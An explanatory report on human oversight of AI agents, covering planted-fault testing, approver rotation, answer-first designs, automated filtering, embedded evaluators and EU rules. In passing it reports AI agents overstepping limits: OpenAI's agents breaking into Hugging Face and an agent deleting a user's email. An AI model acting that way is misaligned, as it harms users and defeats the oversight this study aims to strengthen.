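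Measuring how reliably an operator catches faults takes many planted faults. If she catches 16 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. At one planted fault per 50 actions and 20 actions a day, she would need 50 working days to meet even those 20. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend aggregating data before judging an individual airport screener. A team of ten programmers would together meet 20 faults in a week, but the result would describe only the team's average.

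The faults also have to be realistic. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, some of the planted images look artificial, which could make the technique less effective. A screener who has learned to recognise a badly inserted picture will get a good score without being any better at finding bombs. High scores on planted images therefore don't guarantee good security. In 2015, US undercover inspectors reportedly got banned items through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although American screeners had worked with planted images for years. (Some of the inspectors hid items on their bodies, so X-ray screening was only partly to blame.)

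An employer who planted faults in an agent's work would need to make them resemble the agent's own mistakes. The employer would also need to include several kinds, since trainees in the life-support simulation who had practised with missed alarms were no better at catching wrong diagnoses. Planted commands would have to be prevented from ever running, and the employer would have to remove any planted bug the operator missed before it reached customers. An operator who has seen many fake disasters might assume the next one is fake too. Immediate feedback reduces this risk, because if she objects and no message appears, she knows the danger is real.

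### Changing who approves

If a programmer forgives her agent's failures because she configured it, a colleague could approve its actions instead. GitHub adopted a version of this rule when it launched its coding agent in 2025. The developer who asks the agent for a change can't give the required approval. Otherwise, because the agent is formally the author, she could approve what is largely her own project.

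A colleague is at a disadvantage too, because the builder knows better what the agent should do. Grigorev knew that his agent should create five or six items, not a hundred, and a colleague might have let the larger number pass. A company could keep both advantages by having the builder write down beforehand what the action should change, and having someone else compare this with what the agent proposes. If both read the script, and one catches 20% of its errors and the other 40%, together they will catch 52%, provided that their misses are independent. They will catch fewer if they tend to miss the same errors, or if each reads less carefully because the other is reading too.

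Rotation is meant to limit the habits and loyalties that supervisors develop over time. Auditing offers useful evidence on its effects, because auditors have to know a company well and still be willing to criticise it. Carey and Simnett (2006), in *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality*, found that Australian audit partners who had served a client for a long time were less likely to warn that it might go out of business. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraud in American companies' accounts was more likely during an audit firm's first three years with a client, but found no evidence that it was more likely when the firm had stayed for a long time.

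These results are compatible, because a new firm may not know where to look for problems, and a partner who has known the managers for years may be reluctant to report the ones they know about. Neither study assigned auditors at random, and companies in trouble may change auditors more often, which could explain the early frauds. Still, together the results suggest replacing the partner while keeping the firm's files and the rest of the team. For an AI agent, this would mean changing the approver and giving the new one a record of the agent's past failures.

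An invented example shows why it matters how often a company replaces its approvers. Suppose each new approver catches 30% of an agent's errors in each of her first two months and 50% in her third, then two percentage points fewer each month as she gets used to the agent. Approvers catch an average of 37% if the company replaces them every three months, 41% if it replaces them every seven months, and 29% if it replaces them every two years. Seven months is the best interval with these figures. The right interval for real approvers depends on how fast they learn and how fast their attention fades, which a company could estimate from planted faults.

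Banking offers evidence that different supervisors judge the same institution differently. State and federal regulators take turns supervising many American banks on a fixed schedule, so neither can pick the easier banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2012) found that federal regulators downgraded banks' ratings about twice as often as state regulators did. Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal supervision. More banks failed in states with more lenient regulators, which makes it less likely that state regulators were lenient because they understood their local banks better.

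The paper attributes part of the gap to regulatory capture, in which regulators come to favour the industry they oversee, and part to differences in staff. Because it compares two agencies rather than new and long-serving supervisors, it is only indirect evidence for rotating supervisors. But it suggests an easy test. If two programmers take alternate weeks supervising the same agent on similar work, and one rejects twice as many actions as the other, at least one of them probably trusts the agent too much or too little.

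American regulators have the same worry about their own staff. The GAO, Congress's auditor, recommended that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, rotate the case managers who oversee large banks, to limit close relationships with the banks' management. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that several FDIC examiners said managers had overridden their assessments without consulting the examination team or giving adequate support. According to Starling Insights' *US GAO Urges FDIC to Rotate Case Manager Examiners* (2026), the GAO made the finding in 2024 and repeated its recommendation this year. The examiners' accounts are evidence of a problem, but not that long tenure caused it or that rotation would fix it.

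### Asking for an answer first

An operator who decides on an answer before seeing the machine's advice can compare the two. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to choose ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in meals, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and those who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others.

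Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's may also make them rely less on good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first seems to have made them less willing to agree with the AI in general, without changing their ability to tell good advice from bad. If so, it would help people who rely on a machine too much and harm those who rely on it too little.

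Answering first also does not always protect people from unreliable AI advice. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants answered each question before talking to an AI adviser, but without feedback, the unreliable adviser still persuaded them 48% of the time.

The design also records what the operator would have done alone. An employer who later learned the right answers could use this record, but not an approval log alone, to tell whether she follows the machine too often or in the wrong cases, the distinction that Guo and colleagues draw.

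How much extra time it takes to answer before seeing the AI's output depends on the task. A radiologist has to look at the X-ray anyway, so answering first adds little time. A programmer would have to write the database script herself, which defeats the purpose of using an agent. She could instead predict one result, such as how many records should change, before she sees the agent's plan. That takes a few seconds, and a large mismatch would be hard to ignore, but this check would miss a script that changes the right number of records in the wrong way.

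### Fewer prompts

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half of their working week to read everything their agents produced. In response, employees spent more time monitoring the agents' work as a whole and building tools to show what the agents were doing.

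An automated check can save reviewers' attention by clearing routine actions and sending only the risky ones to a person. This is meant to reduce habituation, which may be why the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment refused so few of the dangerous commands they saw. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the check flags 100, including 9 of the harmful ones. Reading the flagged actions at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours, while reading all 1,000 would take a month of full-time work.

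Filtering also raises the share of harmful actions among those the operator sees from 1% to 9%. If she reviewed everything and refused harmful actions at the testers' rate of 13.6%, she would stop one or two of the ten. With the filter, she would stop as many by refusing 15% of the nine harmful actions she sees, and she would probably refuse more because harmful actions would be less rare among those she sees. The main risk is that the tenth harmful action goes ahead without review.

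The operator may then treat the absence of a prompt as proof that an action is safe, which is a form of automation bias. Someone should therefore read a random sample of the actions that the check clears. The sample has to be large if harmful actions are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one cleared action in 1,000 is harmful, the reader would have to check about 3,000 and find no harmful ones. A company with many programmers could divide that work among them, but one programmer could not do it all.

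### Checking again after an update

After a supplier replaces the model inside an agent, the operator could read all of the agent's output closely for a while, since her record of the old model is a poor guide to the new one. Suppose the old model got 5% of scripts wrong, and she decides to be suspicious of the new one if she finds at least three faulty scripts in its first 20. If the error rate has risen to 20%, she has a 79% chance of finding that many. If it is still 5%, she has a 7.5% chance of a false alarm. At ten minutes a script, the test takes her just over three hours.

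This works only if she recognises the faults. If she notices half of them, her chance of detecting the same rise drops to 32%. She would do better to have the new model redo old jobs whose correct results she knows, since a program can compare the answers without getting tired. This test won't show how the new model handles new kinds of work, and someone has to keep the set of old jobs up to date. Suppliers would also have to announce updates or let customers choose when to accept them.

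Few experiments test this measure directly. The closest evidence comes from the life-support simulation, in which students who had experienced an early failure kept checking more thoroughly for two hours. An update doesn't give operators that kind of warning, because an agent can look exactly the same afterward.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies face a similar choice between knowledge and distance when they let outsiders assess their models. Outside evaluators have to judge a system accurately while working closely with the people who built it, though they aren't operators in the sense used here because they can't approve or stop a model.

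The argument for keeping supervisors close to an AI system's development is that outsiders who see only the finished model miss what happened earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use. The argument is a good one, although Apollo stood to gain from the arrangement it recommends, since it evaluates models for a living and had begun preparing to work inside companies.

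On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access like that of its own employees. One reason, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The update also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in certain agreed categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

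Anthropic compared the six to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of slides from a conference on bank regulation, summarises evidence that examiners' ratings contain insight beyond public data, and that on-site examinations and proximity make those ratings more informative. Regulators have also worried that this closeness could make examiners less independent. American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* recounts that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, planned to move its examiners out of large banks' offices, but its head, Joseph Otting, cancelled the plan.

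The comparison is weakest on power. The law gives bank examiners their authority, and a bank can't dismiss them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR might have to withdraw from much of this work if it had to meet accountants' standards.

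METR has been unusually open about such pressures. In February and March 2026, it assessed how four AI companies used agents internally. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected which redactions it contested and how it designed the exercise, which let any company withdraw silently. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out such claims can be good practice, but a reader can't tell whether METR would have applied the same standard to a company whose cooperation it didn't need.

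In a later assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and concluded that its models were probably improving about twice as fast as before. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had worked only from the company's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms. Anthropic could have vetoed that whole review but removed nothing from it. Evaluators with deeper access learn more that a company wants to keep secret, so the public has to take more of their conclusions on trust.

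Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that one member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

None of this shows that METR's conclusions were too favourable. METR published its complaint about the redactions, and Bot Mutiny reports that it and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also publicised weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. A direct test would be to conceal a known safety lapse from embedded evaluators, with their own managers' agreement, and see whether they found and reported it. Rotating evaluators regularly would weaken personal ties, but few people have the necessary expertise,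 and the evaluators' organisation would still depend on access. Public funding and a legal right of access would address that dependence more directly. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could help such evaluators with funding, access and independence.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on the system too much. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

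These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI for hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The date for AI inside products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside the high-risk rules.

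The article calls for awareness of automation bias, but awareness is one of the weaker remedies. In the experiment with images of cells, a warning that the AI could make mistakes hardly reduced people's errors while they were using it. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to write detailed standards for complying with the Act. These bodies could ask companies to show that overseers catch a reasonable share of planted faults, a requirement that would be harder to meet with a line in a manual. Companies that provide or use AI must already take measures to develop their staff's knowledge of it.

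The US military puts more emphasis on training. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires training that helps them understand what a system can and can't do in realistic conditions. The realism matters because Patriot crews had plenty of drills but little practice in conditions like those they met in Iraq.

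Good judgement sometimes means leaving the controls alone. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whose manual tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the correct angle more reliably than they can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilots still have to monitor the launch. Kahn argues that armed forces are unusually well placed to manage automation bias because they can control how their people train and work. Kahn and colleagues had earlier recommended combining training with better design and procedures, because their cases included failures in all three.

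### The objection that oversight shifts blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that such rules can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. The policies then make a flawed algorithm look safe and let agencies and suppliers blame the person who approved its output. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola raises a similar doubt about recent American rules, which often assume that having a person review the output is enough to preserve accountability.

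If the programmer's employer expects her to approve 250 actions a day but gives her time to read only 50, she will approve most of them unread. If one of these destroys a database, the log will contain her name, even though her employer decided how much she could check and may have saved a good deal of money by limiting her time.

One reply is that responsibility doesn't have to rest only with the last person who clicked. Kahn agrees that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security, but expects armed forces to write rules that hold commanders as well as operators responsible for accidents with autonomous systems, as they do when a ship runs aground. This answers the objection only if investigators apply the rules to the people who set the workload and chose the system.

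Another reply is that oversight sometimes works. Summer Yue, for example, stopped her agent while it was deleting her email. Dissanayake and colleagues also found large differences between beginners and advanced programmers in their coding experiment. These cases show that Green's conclusion doesn't hold for every operator and task, but they don't help an agency that has never measured how its own staff perform.

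Green's remedy takes account of this. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would have to be able to review and approve the case before the agency went ahead. Agencies could still use human oversight where people can do it well. Planted faults would supply some of the evidence that oversight works. They would also make it harder to shift blame, because an employer who knows that its approvers catch one harmful action in seven can't easily claim after an accident that it had relied on them to stop it.
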